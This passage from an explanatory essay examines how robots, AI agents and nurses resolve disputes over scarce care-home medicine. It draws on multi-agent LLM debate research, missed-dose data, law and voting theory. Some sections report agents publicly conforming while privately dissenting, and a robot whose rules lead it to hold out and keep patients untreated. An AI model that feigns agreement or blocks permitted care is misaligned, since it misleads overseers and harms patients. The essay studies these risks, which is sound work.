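| Claude and GPT | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

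GPT rarely changed its position, so when it reached agreement with another model after first disagreeing, the other model had usually changed its answer. In the other version, however, where the models spoke in turn, GPT agreed with Claude in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude spoke first, while Claude agreed with GPT in the first round only about 40% of the time when GPT spoke first.

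Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model that separates repeating an earlier verdict from following other models. The odds that GPT would give a particular verdict were 8.3 times as high if it had given that verdict in the previous round. Each other model that had already given the verdict in the current round multiplied the odds by 9.2. This second figure was 5.2 for Gemini and about 1, meaning no effect, for Claude. GPT therefore tended to keep a verdict it had already given, but readily adopted one that it read before giving its own.

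When all three models spoke in turn, nearly every debate ended in consensus, but the speaking order could change the verdict. In more than 70% of the debates where GPT spoke first and Claude third, the models cleared the person who had described the quarrel. That effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. A care home that saw only the final agreement would not know that a different speaking order might have led to a different verdict.

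Telling the models that consensus mattered as much as correctness did not make them agree more often. They changed their verdicts more often, but apparently moved to different verdicts instead of a common one.

Some of the changes may have nothing to do with persuasion. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) points out that a model's answer can change simply because someone asks it again. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once, so they cannot say how many disputes would have ended differently on a second run. The three models are also old, and newer ones that reason at length may respond differently to speaking order. A home can reduce the effect of speaking order by having every agent commit to a verdict in writing before it reads anyone else's.

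### Training models to reach agreement

Developers can also train a model to negotiate. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model. They used another model to generate 1,100 dilemmas. In one, a hospital has a single ventilator and two critical patients, one a young parent and the other an elderly scientist whose research could save thousands. They also prepared 25 pairs of opposing outlooks, such as following protocol strictly versus improvising.

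In each exercise, the model took one outlook and a copy took the other. They exchanged messages for up to seven turns. After each turn, a separate model judged whether they had agreed on one concrete plan. It scored any agreed plan from 0 to 5 on "Collective Agency", roughly how far the plan expands everyone's ability to understand, act and support one another. It gave a score of 0 if they had not agreed.

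The model negotiated each dilemma eight times, and the training compared the results:

adjustment = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Training makes messages more likely if their negotiation received a positive adjustment and less likely if it received a negative one. If seven negotiations end in plans that score 4 and the eighth fails, each success gets an adjustment of about +0.4 and the failure gets about −2.6.

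On dilemmas held back for testing, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97% during training, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. A different judge model preferred the trained model's resolutions to the original model's in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on how the models generated their text. Practice at negotiating seems to have mattered, because a version that the researchers trained towards the same values without negotiation won only about 40% of its comparisons with the original.

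The training gives every failed negotiation a score of zero, whether a negotiator refuses a plan because it would betray the patient it speaks for or simply wanders off the subject. The model therefore learns to accept almost any plan to avoid deadlock. Two copies with the same training may still reach a balanced result, but bargaining theory predicts that such a model would concede too much to an opponent that is less averse to deadlock. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may reflect premature compromise and that they did not measure how well the plans served both sides.

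In one of their examples, a therapist's client confesses to a serious crime for which somebody else is in prison. One agent defends the client's confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model recommends guiding the client to confess voluntarily, and states that this ensures the prisoner's release. The judge preferred this answer to the original model's less practical one. But the recommendation can free the prisoner only if the client agrees to confess, and the two principles conflict most sharply if the client refuses.

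### One model in several roles

Agents can also agree because they are the same model with different instructions. Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, tested this with seven agents that each had an assigned priority, such as security, simplicity or performance. Each agent read a debate among advocates of three policies, then ranked the policies without seeing the others' rankings. Some runs used one model for all seven agents, and others used a different model for each.

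Sela measured how strongly the agents' first choices clustered on one policy. The score is 14% when the most popular policy gets three of the seven first choices and 100% when it gets all seven.

| Question | One model | Seven models |
|---|---|---|
| How to protect children at risk | 70.9% | 46.1% |
| How to make housing affordable | 46.0% | 22.9% |

On the first question, these figures mean that the leading policy got an average of about 5.6 out of seven votes with one model and 4.5 with seven models. On housing, the averages were about 4.5 and 3.4. The choice of models also affected which housing policy won. With one model, public housing won 23 of 25 runs, which alone would have made the question look nearly settled. With seven models, rent control won 15 of 35 runs, public housing won 12, deregulation won 3, and 5 ended in a tie.

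More disagreement is not always better, because some of it can come from a weak model misunderstanding its role. Sela therefore had a stronger model check whether each agent's reasoning followed from its assigned priority. When two agents had priorities that should conflict, both reasoned from their priorities in only about half the cases. Sela calls it "suspect agreement" when two such agents agree but at least one is not reasoning from its priority. This happened in 21% of the pairs on child protection and about 8% on housing. All seven models were small, and larger ones may keep to their roles better.

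Even after discussion, a group of agents may still favor the answer its underlying model already leaned toward. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents different facts and opposing opening positions on yes-or-no questions, then compared the majority view after discussion with the answer the same model gave when asked directly. The two matched in 59% to 76% of cases, compared with about half expected from guessing.

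If a care home buys all its robots from one manufacturer, their unanimous support for LOTTERY may therefore count for little more than one robot's support. Buying from several manufacturers would help, but different models can still share a preference. In the kidney study by Hosseini and colleagues, for example, most of the models preferred to choose at random between patients who differed only in past behaviour.

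### Facts that disappear during discussion

A group may also agree because it no longer considers the facts that made the question hard. Wan and colleagues broke 710 moral disputes and 1,044 news stories into short factual statements and marked the ones that could change a reader's judgment as critical. They divided the statements among several agents and checked after each of three rounds which statements still appeared in any agent's message.

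By the end, between 22% and 72% of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's messages. The largest losses were in groups running GPT-4.1 on the news stories. On the moral disputes, groups running GPT-4.1 lost 54% to 65% of the facts, while groups running Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5 lost 22% to 23%. As the facts disappeared, the agents' positions moved closer together.

Repeated rewriting explains only part of this loss. When GPT-4.1 agents restated their views on the news stories three times without reading one another's messages, they lost 19% of the critical facts, compared with 68% in full discussion. The set-up also contributed, because in later rounds each agent received its own last message and the others' messages but not the original facts, and had to write a single paragraph. The agents were instructed to keep the details, but they could not recover a fact that nobody had repeated.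 A home that gave every agent continued access to the patients' records would probably lose fewer facts.

Specific facts were more likely to disappear than general ones. In the medicine example, "patient one is allergic to this drug" could become "some patients have complicating conditions", which is true but would not stop anyone from giving patient one the drug. Formal argument graphs have the same weakness if someone leaves out the allergy. Wan and colleagues also ran discussions on moral disputes that the model judged correctly when it had all the facts. After discussion, the group judged wrongly in 19% of cases. The missing facts are a likely cause, though the agents' opposing starting positions may have contributed.

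The remedies Wan and colleagues tried only partly helped. Telling agents to be stubborn preserved their disagreements but saved few facts. Combining GPT, Gemini and Qwen models worked better. After three rounds of news discussions, 60% of the critical facts remained, compared with 36% for a mixture of GPT versions. As the shared facts dwindled, a single agent with false information could do more damage, and its claims appeared in 59% of the groups' final messages.

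### Groups that accept more harm than their members

Even copies of one model can reach a different moral judgment together than each reaches alone. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it is to harm somebody for the greater good. Each model answered alone and in groups of two or three copies, which discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgment.

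Groups rated direct harm, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, as more acceptable than models did alone, with the odds of a higher rating rising by about 80%. All six models shifted in this direction, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Keshmirian and colleagues call this a utilitarian boost, after the view that the right action is the one with the greatest total benefit. They found no significant shift when the harm was indirect, such as flipping a switch that diverts a danger towards one person. Every member of a group was the same model, so the result cannot be a compromise between different outlooks.

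Groups of people also become more utilitarian than individuals. In a 2025 study by Rokosz and colleagues, this happened because groups paid more attention to consequences. The models varied more, with GPT-4.1 becoming more willing to break a moral rule when doing so brought the best outcome, and Qwen3 becoming more willing to break rules in general. A group of robots may therefore reach the same verdict as a human ethics committee for different reasons, and disagree with it on the next case.

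This finding matters more for a question such as whether to sedate one disruptive resident so that twenty others can sleep than for the choice between the three plans for the medicine. Withholding a scarce dose is closer to the indirect cases, so the finding does not predict that robots would favour any of the plans. A manufacturer might test its robot alone, find that it refuses to sedate the resident, and sell the home several robots that would agree to do so after talking among themselves. Tests therefore need to cover groups as well as single robots.

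### How to check a consensus

An agent may support a plan in front of the group and give a different answer when asked alone. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) reports that most earlier studies comparing the two found that agents agreed in the discussion but kept their own view in private or returned to it. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looked inside the models and found that agents that gave in to a majority could still carry a trace of the premise behind their original answer. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 55% to 65% of agents with private objections to a policy went along with it, whatever the size of the group. But these agents were instructed to fit in, so the figure is weak evidence of how often agents conform without such instructions.

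Agents can also come to accept a falsehood in private while rarely endorsing it in public, as *Believed but Not Said* found by tracking both kinds of answer in every round. The transcript of a discussion is therefore not enough to show what its members would say afterwards.

A care home could ask each agent for a private verdict before the talks and again afterwards. It should ask which plan the agent considers best and, separately, whether the agent can accept the group's plan, because consensus requires only acceptance. In this invented result, all three agents have voted for MIXED in front of the others:

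| Agent speaks for | Best plan before | Best plan after | Accepts MIXED in private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | URGENCY | URGENCY | Yes |
| Manager | LOTTERY | MIXED | Yes |
| Relative of the third-sickest patient | URGENCY | URGENCY | No |

The manager's agent has changed its view, and the nurse's agent has accepted a compromise. The public vote was unanimous, but the group has not reached consensus, because the relative's agent has only gone along with the others. To test whether the arguments changed the manager's agent's view, the home could put the same question again to a copy that had not read the discussion. If the copy also switched to MIXED, the arguments probably did not cause the change. Even then, the private answers are only more text from the same model, and *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* cautions that no single measure of this kind establishes what a model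 believes.

Lost facts need a different check. Wan and colleagues suggest that groups keep a shared record of the evidence and verify it before they declare a consensus. For the medicine shortage, the record would list each patient's condition and allergies, the number of doses, the time of the next delivery, and any patient who has declined treatment. When the group announces its plan, somebody compares its stated reasons with the list. A missing fact may have been irrelevant, but if an allergy is missing, the group should reopen the discussion. A nurse should approve the list, because human reviewers agreed with only 77% of the program's decisions about which facts were critical.

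The home should also keep a record of dissent. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) argues that when a question turns on values, disagreement may be a lasting feature of the case rather than a fault to remove. It proposes using the pattern of agreement and disagreement to determine whether a group should decide, look for more information or refer the case to someone else. Cooper and Velásquez likewise want a person to review any rejection the moderator could not resolve. A record of only the final votes would omit the changes agents requested in the third round, which show what each side still wanted when it could no longer ask for changes.

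A fuller record would list every request and what the moderator did with it. The doctor would see that one agent had asked for a guaranteed dose for the third-sickest patient and had not got it, and would know which family to telephone before anyone opened the cupboard. If the record showed only that three agents had accepted MIXED, there would seem to be nothing left to discuss.

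## What a failed negotiation costs patients

In the medicine example, a deadlock leaves all six patients without the drug. Two would have gone without it under any of the three plans, so the shortage accounts for two of the missed doses and the deadlock for the other four.

Some of those four doses may have gone to patients whom both the nurse and the robot wanted to treat. URGENCY and MIXED both guarantee a dose to the two sickest patients. If the nurse holds out for URGENCY and the robot for MIXED, those two go untreated because the nurse and the robot disagree about who should get the other two doses. If the robot holds out for LOTTERY, nobody can say which four patients would have won the draw, but each of the six loses a two-in-three chance of a dose.

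### Treating the patients who are not in dispute

A care home could release each dose as soon as the parties agree on who should get it, rather than hold back every dose until they settle the whole dispute.

If the dispute is between URGENCY and MIXED, the two sickest patients can get their doses immediately. If the talks then fail, four patients go without a dose instead of six.

Until somebody draws the names for LOTTERY, nobody can tell which patients both it and URGENCY would treat. The nurse and the robot could hold the draw immediately, without promising to follow it, and treat every drawn patient who is also among the four sickest, since both plans would treat them. There would be at least two such patients, because the draw picks four names and only two of the six patients are outside the four sickest.

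| Patients whom both plans would treat | Number of possible draws (out of 15) | Doses still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

On average, 2.67 of the four doses reach patients straight away, and no patient does worse than in a complete deadlock. But if the talks later fail, each of the four sickest patients will have had a two-in-three chance of a dose, and the other two will have had no chance. A robot whose rules require equal chances might refuse to start on those terms.

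Partial agreement can also make the remaining dispute harder to settle, because once two or three patients have their medicine, a stubborn negotiator puts fewer people at risk by holding out. Partial agreement cannot help if there is only one dose.

### How often patients already miss doses

Missed doses are common in ordinary care. Rostami, Heal and colleagues analysed records for 5,708 patients in 37 English hospitals in *Prevalence, nature and risk factors for medication administration omissions* (2019). Staff had noted whether each patient missed any regular medicine in the previous 24 hours. They found that 30% of patients had missed at least one, not counting omissions with a valid clinical reason, such as withholding a blood-pressure drug from a patient whose pressure was already low.

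Of the 2,256 patients with any kind of omission, 51% had refused a dose, which is their right. The patients in the medicine example are more like the 19% who missed a dose because the medicine was not available.

Care homes have the same problem. *Medication omission rates in New Zealand residential aged care homes* reports that residents missed 2.93% of 31.9 million doses. The average resident was due nearly ten doses a day, so each missed about one dose every three and a half days on average. Residents refused about a third of the missed doses.

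Staff also miss doses in intensive care. Machado, Henrique and colleagues (2024) found in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* that staff in two units in Rio de Janeiro had omitted 63 of 1,467 doses of drugs against infection (4.29%). Omissions affected 4% of the prescriptions that nurses had double-checked and 14% of the others. That is a reduction of about 70%, although the paper gives it as 30%. Nurses may have double-checked more often when they were less busy, so double-checking may not account for all of the difference. Machado and colleagues could not observe how the missed doses affected patients.

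Most missed doses probably do little harm, but some are fatal. Härkänen, Vehviläinen-Julkunen and colleagues, in *Medication administration errors and mortality*, examined 229 deaths that hospital staff in England and Wales attributed to errors in giving medicine between 2007 and 2016. Omissions were the largest category, with 72 deaths (31.4%). Simpson, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Bedside Medication Management*, cite a lower figure of 18% from earlier British research, which counted serious harm as well as death and covered medication incidents more broadly. Both percentages are shares of the worst incidents that staff chose to report, not the chance that a missed dose will kill someone. The 229 deaths came from more than 517,000 reported errors.

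A missed dose can also cause great suffering without changing how long a patient lives. *Learning from end-of-life injectable medication patient safety incidents in the community* (Bowers, Gwyn and colleagues, 2026) covers 419 reports about injections meant to relieve pain, breathlessness or agitation in dying people. The main problem in 206 of them was giving the drug. These included 128 missed doses and 127 delays, and 30 patients died in considerable distress. The researchers deliberately included many severe cases, so the numbers do not measure how often such injections go wrong.

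### Human systems and human disagreements

All these omissions arose in human systems, from causes such as empty shelves, poor handovers and too few staff. Better organisation can prevent some of them. Simpson and colleagues found that missed doses fell from 7.9% to 4.5% when pharmacy technicians on two wards in Tasmania began keeping each patient's medicines near the bed. Shortages also delay treatment. Hallal, Hoteit and colleagues (2025) interviewed 36 Lebanese hospital pharmacists for *Perceptions, attitudes and experiences of hospital pharmacists working in the private sector*. About 45% reported such delays, and about half considered rationing.

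None of these studies reports a deadlock between a person and a robot, and the shortage that Frasheri and colleagues describe is hypothetical. The figures therefore show what missed doses can do to patients, but not how often negotiations with robots would cause them. Hospital records might not reveal such a deadlock either. The form used to collect the English figures has categories for refusal, unavailable medicine and a patient's absence from the ward, but none for a disagreement among those giving the drug, so a deadlock would probably appear under "other reasons" or with no reason given.

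One of the reports that Bowers and colleagues quote does describe a disagreement between people. A community nurse wanted a doctor to visit a dying patient at home, but the doctor on duty did not think it necessary. A second doctor reviewed the request and arranged a visit. By then the medicines stored in the patient's home were out of date, so there was nothing to give, and the nurse who reported the incident classed the harm as severe. The patient waited while the community nurse and the first doctor disagreed, though they may have disagreed about the patient's condition rather than about ethics.

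### When an hour matters and when a day does not

The harm from a stalled negotiation depends heavily on the drug. The US agency that runs Medicare calls a medicine time-critical if giving it more than 30 minutes early or late might cause harm or significantly weaken its effect, according to *Optimization of inpatient medication administration among persons with Parkinson's disease*. Insulin is a standard example. Taking a cholesterol tablet a day late, by contrast, usually does no harm.

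Researchers have studied delay most closely in sepsis, life-threatening organ failure triggered by infection. Current international guidelines recommend antibiotics within one hour if sepsis is probable or the patient is in shock, and within three hours if sepsis is only possible and there is no shock. *Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis* (Conlon, Seelye and colleagues, 2026) compared 29,647 patients at Michigan hospitals. It counted treatment as timely if it began within three hours of arrival for patients with low blood pressure, or within five hours for everyone else. After adjustment for differences between patients, 18.9% of those treated in time died within 30 days, compared with 21.0% of those who waited longer. If the delay caused the difference, it led to about one extra death for every 48 patients who waited longer.

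In *Adverse effects of delayed antimicrobial treatment and surgical source control in adults*, Rüddel, Thomas-Rüddel and colleagues (2022) estimated that each hour of delay in giving antibiotics raised the risk of death within 28 days by 0.42 percentage points among 4,792 patients in German intensive care units. When they grouped the patients by waiting time, those who waited up to six hours did not die significantly more often than those treated within the first hour, but waits of more than six hours raised the odds of death by 41%. In children, *Delays to Antibiotics in the Emergency Department and Risk of Mortality* found that the odds of death rose once the delay passed five and a half hours.

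*Antimicrobials administration time in patients with suspected sepsis*, however, found no significant rise in deaths with each hour of delay. The disagreement is hard to resolve because researchers can hardly delay treatment for patients with sepsis on purpose. Most studies instead compare patients whom doctors treated sooner with those they treated later, and the two groups differ in other ways. Doctors tend to treat the most obviously ill patients first, which can hide the benefit of speed. Patients with confusing symptoms may wait longer and also be sicker than they look, which can make fast treatment seem more beneficial than it is.

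In *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock*, a study of 15,317 patients, 35.9% of those who got antibiotics within an hour died in hospital, compared with 47.4% of the rest. After adjustment for severity and other factors, early treatment reduced the risk of death at any given time by only about 6%. Most of the gap therefore seems to reflect differences between the patients rather than how long they waited.

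These studies also measure the effects of late treatment rather than no treatment. A deadlock that lasts until morning would be longer than most of the delays they examined, so their figures probably understate the harm it would do to a patient with sepsis.

The evidence on Parkinson's disease is weaker, although doctors have good reason to treat its main drug, levodopa, as urgent. Levodopa wears off within hours, and a late dose can leave a patient rigid, confused or at risk of falling. *Missing Dosages and Neuroleptic Usage May Prolong Length of Stay* (Martinez-Ramirez, Giugni and colleagues, 2015) examined 339 hospital visits by people with the disease. Patients with at least one late or missed dose stayed 8.2 days on average, compared with 3.6 days for the others. The late or missed doses may have slowed their recovery, but a patient who stays longer also has more chances to miss one.

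Hospitals often fail to treat such drugs as urgent. Elder, Lash and Tomkins‐Tinch (2026) report in *An Underrecognized Problem* that staff gave levodopa at only 32% of 282 emergency visits by older patients who took the drug, and within 30 minutes of the scheduled time at 4%. Some patients may have taken their own tablets, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone was harmed. *Prevalence, nature and predictors of omitted medication doses in mental health hospitals* found that preventable omissions were twice as common for time-critical doses as for others.

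A care home should not let the negotiators judge how long a drug can wait. A doctor or pharmacist can set the latest safe time for each patient's medicine before any dispute begins. If a patient needs a drug by 10.00 and a robot takes 20 minutes to deliver it, the talks must end by 9.40.

### When another round is worth holding

A latest safe time sets an outer limit, but it may be wise to stop sooner. Suppose the parties already have a plan that they could both accept, such as MIXED, and are wondering whether to look for a better one. Another round is worth holding only if

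p × G > D + r × L

Here p is the chance that the round produces a better plan, and G is how much better that plan would be. D is the harm that the delay does to patients. r is the added risk that the talks end with no decision, and L is what patients would lose in that case.

In an illustrative example, handing out the doses under MIXED scores 100 points more than leaving them in the cupboard, and a better plan would add another 10. Each round of negotiation adds a 1% risk of no decision, which lowers the expected score by 1 point. The delay lowers it by another 2 points per round if the drug is urgent and 0.1 if it is not.

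| Round | Chance of a better plan | Expected gain | Expected cost, urgent drug | Expected cost, non-urgent drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 25% | 2.5 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10% | 1 | 3 | 1.1 |

With the urgent drug, the parties should hold one more round and then stop. With the non-urgent drug, they can hold two more, but a third is not worthwhile, almost entirely because of the risk of deadlock. That risk matters even for robots that negotiate in about a second, as those in the airport tests did. Their talks cause almost no delay, but they can still end with nobody getting the elevator or the medicine.

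The German sepsis figures give a rough idea of D for a very urgent drug. If each hour of delay really adds 0.42 percentage points to a patient's risk of death, a 20-minute round adds 0.14 points. Across the four patients who will eventually get a dose, that is one extra death in about 180 rounds. This may be acceptable if the round is likely to correct a serious mistake, such as overlooking an allergy, but it is much harder to justify for a small improvement in fairness.

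G is the hardest quantity to agree on, because the parties disagree about which plans are better. In the bargaining example, a weighted draw is worth 7 to the robot and MIXED is worth 6, while the nurse gives both plans a 7. The robot would therefore see some point in another round and the nurse would see none. But both think losing all four doses would be far worse than settling for their second choice, so they can agree that L is large compared with G even if they never agree on G itself.

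The rule also assumes that a treatment decision can still be made when the talks end. If the parties have no acceptable plan and the home has no other way to decide, stopping leads to the outcome they are trying to avoid, so they should continue for as long as the drug could still help. It is safer to agree at the start on a provisional plan that takes effect at the deadline unless they find a better one. Whoever likes the provisional plan has a reason to stall, so the home should choose one that is nobody's favourite.

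### Whether failing to decide is morally different

A nurse might still feel that deadlock is the more innocent outcome, because nobody has decided against any patient. Choosing four patients also means choosing two who will go without, and somebody has to put their names on a list.

The view that harming people is worse than failing to help them, which many philosophers hold, does not support deadlock. Philippa Foot, who defended a version of it, discussed a similar shortage in 1967. One patient needs the whole supply of a drug to survive, and five others could each survive on a fifth of it. Foot thought the doctor should save the five. The doctor does not kill the sixth patient by doing so, because the choice is between two duties to help and there is not enough of the drug to meet both.

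The same reasoning applies to the care home. Under URGENCY the nurse fails to help the two least sick patients but does not harm them, just as the nurse and the robot fail to help all six in a deadlock. The home can blame a shortage of medicine for leaving two patients untreated, but not for failing the other four in a deadlock, because it had doses for them.

Failing to help can be as blameworthy as doing harm. James Rachels argued in 1975 that a man who watches his young cousin drown, because he wants an inheritance, is as bad as one who drowns the child himself. Unlike that man, neither the nurse nor the robot aims for anyone to suffer, and each may be acting on a sincere principle. This makes the nurse less blameworthy than the man in Rachels's example, but the patients lose just as much.

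Someone who cares about equality has a better option in LOTTERY than in deadlock, because LOTTERY gives all six patients the same chance and still treats four of them. Deadlock can also be defended as treating the six equally, but this is what philosophers call levelling down, in which people become more equal only because some lose and nobody gains.

The most serious argument for holding out is that integrity permits a person to refuse to do something wrong, even when refusing leads to a worse result. Few would blame a nurse for rejecting a plan to treat the four most popular patients. The argument is weaker against URGENCY or LOTTERY, since thoughtful people defend both. It is also not enough to justify a deadlock, because a nurse who believes that lotteries are wrong has a reason not to draw the names, but that belief is not by itself a reason to stop a colleague from drawing them. The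 same is true of a robot whose rules forbid URGENCY. The home can respect both objections by letting either party step aside and record its reasons, as long as neither one's consent is needed to open the cupboard.

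## Deciding without agreement: supervisors, votes, queues and lotteries

If neither the nurse nor the robot can keep the cupboard shut, the home needs another method for deciding which four patients get a dose. It can leave the choice to a supervisor, hold a vote, serve patients in order of arrival or draw lots. The home should choose the method before any dispute starts, because a nurse and a robot who can't agree on a plan are unlikely to agree on a method when both can see which plan each method would favour.

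### A supervisor decides

Under this rule, a named supervisor hears both sides and picks a plan. In the medicine example, the supervisor would be the doctor, and the decision might take no longer than a phone call. A supervisor can also add options, which a vote or a lottery cannot. If the doctor can prescribe a different drug for two of the patients, or borrow two doses from a hospital, nobody has to go without treatment.

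The rule doesn't work if nobody can reach the supervisor. In the medicine example, the nurse and the robot have to decide only because the doctor is away, so a home that relies on the doctor alone has no fallback. It could instead keep a list of deputies with a time limit for reaching each person, such as ten minutes for the doctor and then ten for a pharmacist on call. The doctor could also decide in advance by leaving a written instruction to use a particular plan if the drug runs short. Jiminy's rules of precedence are similar, since somebody ranks the stakeholders before the dispute.

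The rule also assumes that the supervisor will decide carefully. *Drug Shortage and Ethical Issues* (Wai, 2024) cites American guidelines for hospital pharmacists, according to which who chooses the patients when a drug is scarce "varies widely and is rarely guided by careful, transparent, and inclusive deliberation". A doctor who answers the phone at night may also hear only one side. If the robot summarises the dispute and recommends LOTTERY, a tired doctor may just say yes, and the robot will in effect have made the decision.

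### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires makers to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

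These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that other EU safety laws cover. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the later date applies to medical devices.

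It is unclear how the law would treat the nurse-robot. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that draft guidelines give the example of a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department. Ranking care-home residents for a scarce drug is similar, but it happens outside an emergency department. If the robot is a medical device, the later date may apply. If it counts as machinery, it will fall under separate rules, which the Commission must bring into line with the AI Act's protections by August 2028.

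A maker that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. A private care home could therefore still buy exempt robots years after the law takes effect. The terms are stricter for systems meant for public authorities.

Once the duties apply, a high-risk robot would probably be illegal if its refusal could keep the cupboard locked and no person could override it. But the law sets no rule about who should get the doses, nor does it require a supervisor to answer the phone within ten minutes. Using a stop button to halt the robot safely could still leave six patients untreated.

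### A vote

A vote between the nurse and the robot would end in a tie, so voting can help only if somebody else joins. Suppose the doctor returns and takes one of three equal votes. The nurse ranks URGENCY first, MIXED second and LOTTERY third, while the robot ranks them in the opposite order. They vote on two plans at a time:

| Choice | Nurse's vote | Robot's vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| URGENCY or MIXED | URGENCY | MIXED | The doctor's preference |
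| URGENCY or LOTTERY | URGENCY | LOTTERY | The doctor's preference |
| MIXED or LOTTERY | MIXED | LOTTERY | The doctor's preference |

The nurse's and the robot's votes cancel each other out every time, so the group's ranking is the same as if the doctor had decided alone.

Voting on pairs can still produce a winner when asking each voter to name one favourite would end in a tie. If the doctor's favourite is MIXED, each plan gets one vote and the group is deadlocked again. In pairs, MIXED wins because it beats URGENCY with the votes of the doctor and the robot, and LOTTERY with the votes of the doctor and the nurse.

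But voting on pairs can fail in another way, which the French mathematician Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose the three voters have these rankings instead:

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | URGENCY | MIXED | LOTTERY | Need should decide as far as possible |
| Robot | LOTTERY | URGENCY | MIXED | The same principle should apply to all six patients |
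| Doctor | MIXED | LOTTERY | URGENCY | Everyone should have a chance, and the two sickest should be safe |

URGENCY now beats MIXED by two votes to one, MIXED beats LOTTERY by two to one, and LOTTERY beats URGENCY by two to one. This is a majority cycle, so whichever plan the group adopts, two of the three voters would prefer a different one.

The group could vote on two of the plans and then put the winner against the third, but the result would depend on the order, because the plan that enters last wins if everyone votes sincerely. Somebody who wanted LOTTERY would put URGENCY against MIXED first. The nurse, who prefers URGENCY, could respond by voting for MIXED in that first vote. MIXED would then win both votes, and the nurse would get a second choice instead of a third. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that voters can sometimes gain by voting insincerely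 under any voting method, unless it uses chance, allows only two options to win or gives one voter all the power.

Cycles are uncommon in a group this small. If every ranking were equally likely, three voters would produce a cycle in 12 of 216 combinations, or about 6% of the time. A cycle is impossible if nobody ranks MIXED last, and people who see MIXED as halfway between the other two plans have no reason to rank it last.

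### Whether a robot should have a vote

People usually get a vote because they have to live with the result or answer for it, and a robot does neither. If a robot votes according to its maker's rules, the maker gets a say in the decisions of every home that buys one.

Without a vote, a robot can still tell the voters about allergies and recent test results, and step aside if its rules forbid the plan they choose. The best argument for giving it a vote is that it may represent someone who cannot take part, such as a resident with dementia whose wishes it has on record. But that vote belongs to the resident, and a relative could cast it.

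Giving votes to robots that run the same model makes the problem worse. If the home has two such robots and each has a vote, they can outvote the nurse, so LOTTERY always wins. The home could then change its policy on scarce medicine just by buying another robot.

Copies also add little evidence on questions of fact. Suppose three voters must say which of two patients is sicker, and each is right 70% of the time. If they err independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. If two of them are copies that always give the same answer, those two decide every vote, so the majority is right only 70% of the time. A home that gives robots votes should therefore allow each model at most one vote, however many machines run it.

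The patients have a much stronger claim to vote, but a majority of them could treat the rest badly. There are four doses, so any four patients could vote to share them among themselves, however sick the other two were. If the patients could choose only between URGENCY and LOTTERY, and each voted for their own best chance of a dose, URGENCY would win four to two. Residents could reduce this problem by voting on a rule long before any shortage, when nobody knows who will be ill.

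### A queue

First come, first served requires no judgment about anyone's needs or values. When Memon and colleagues' robots use this rule to settle a deadlock over an elevator, the robot that arrived first uses it, and the other waits, looks for another elevator or changes its plan. The rule suits elevators because it is easy to see who came first and the wait is short.

In the medicine example, it is hard to say who comes first, because all six patients live in the home and need the drug on the same night. The order could depend on who rang the call bell first, but the sickest patient may be too weak to ring it. It could follow the evening medicine round, but if the round always starts at the same end of the corridor, the residents at the other end will lose out in every shortage. With a new draw for each shortage, a resident would have only a 1 in 27 chance of missing out three times in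 a row.

Bond, Sandman and Gustavsson (2025), in *Using a lottery to resolve indeterminacy when allocating resources for drugs*, compare queues with lotteries for allocating expensive drugs for rare diseases. Queues seem to need little administration, and they take account of waiting time. If the supply is steady, everyone in a queue eventually reaches the front, though perhaps too late for the treatment to work. An unlucky patient could lose every lottery. In surveys, the public has also considered queues fairer than lotteries.

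Defenders of queues argue that queues are impartial as long as the person in charge has no reason to expect one patient to arrive before another. Bond and colleagues object that this makes fairness depend on that person's ignorance. Money, transport and child care affect how soon people can see a doctor, whether or not the person in charge knows it. Defenders can reasonably reply that a hospital is not responsible for correcting every inequality in society, but a hospital that could easily draw lots is still choosing to let those inequalities determine who gets treated.

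The case for a queue is stronger when patients arrive one at a time, because a lottery has to wait until enough people have arrived, and some may get worse in the meantime. In the medicine example, all six names are already known, so a draw causes no such delay.

### A lottery for 450 doses

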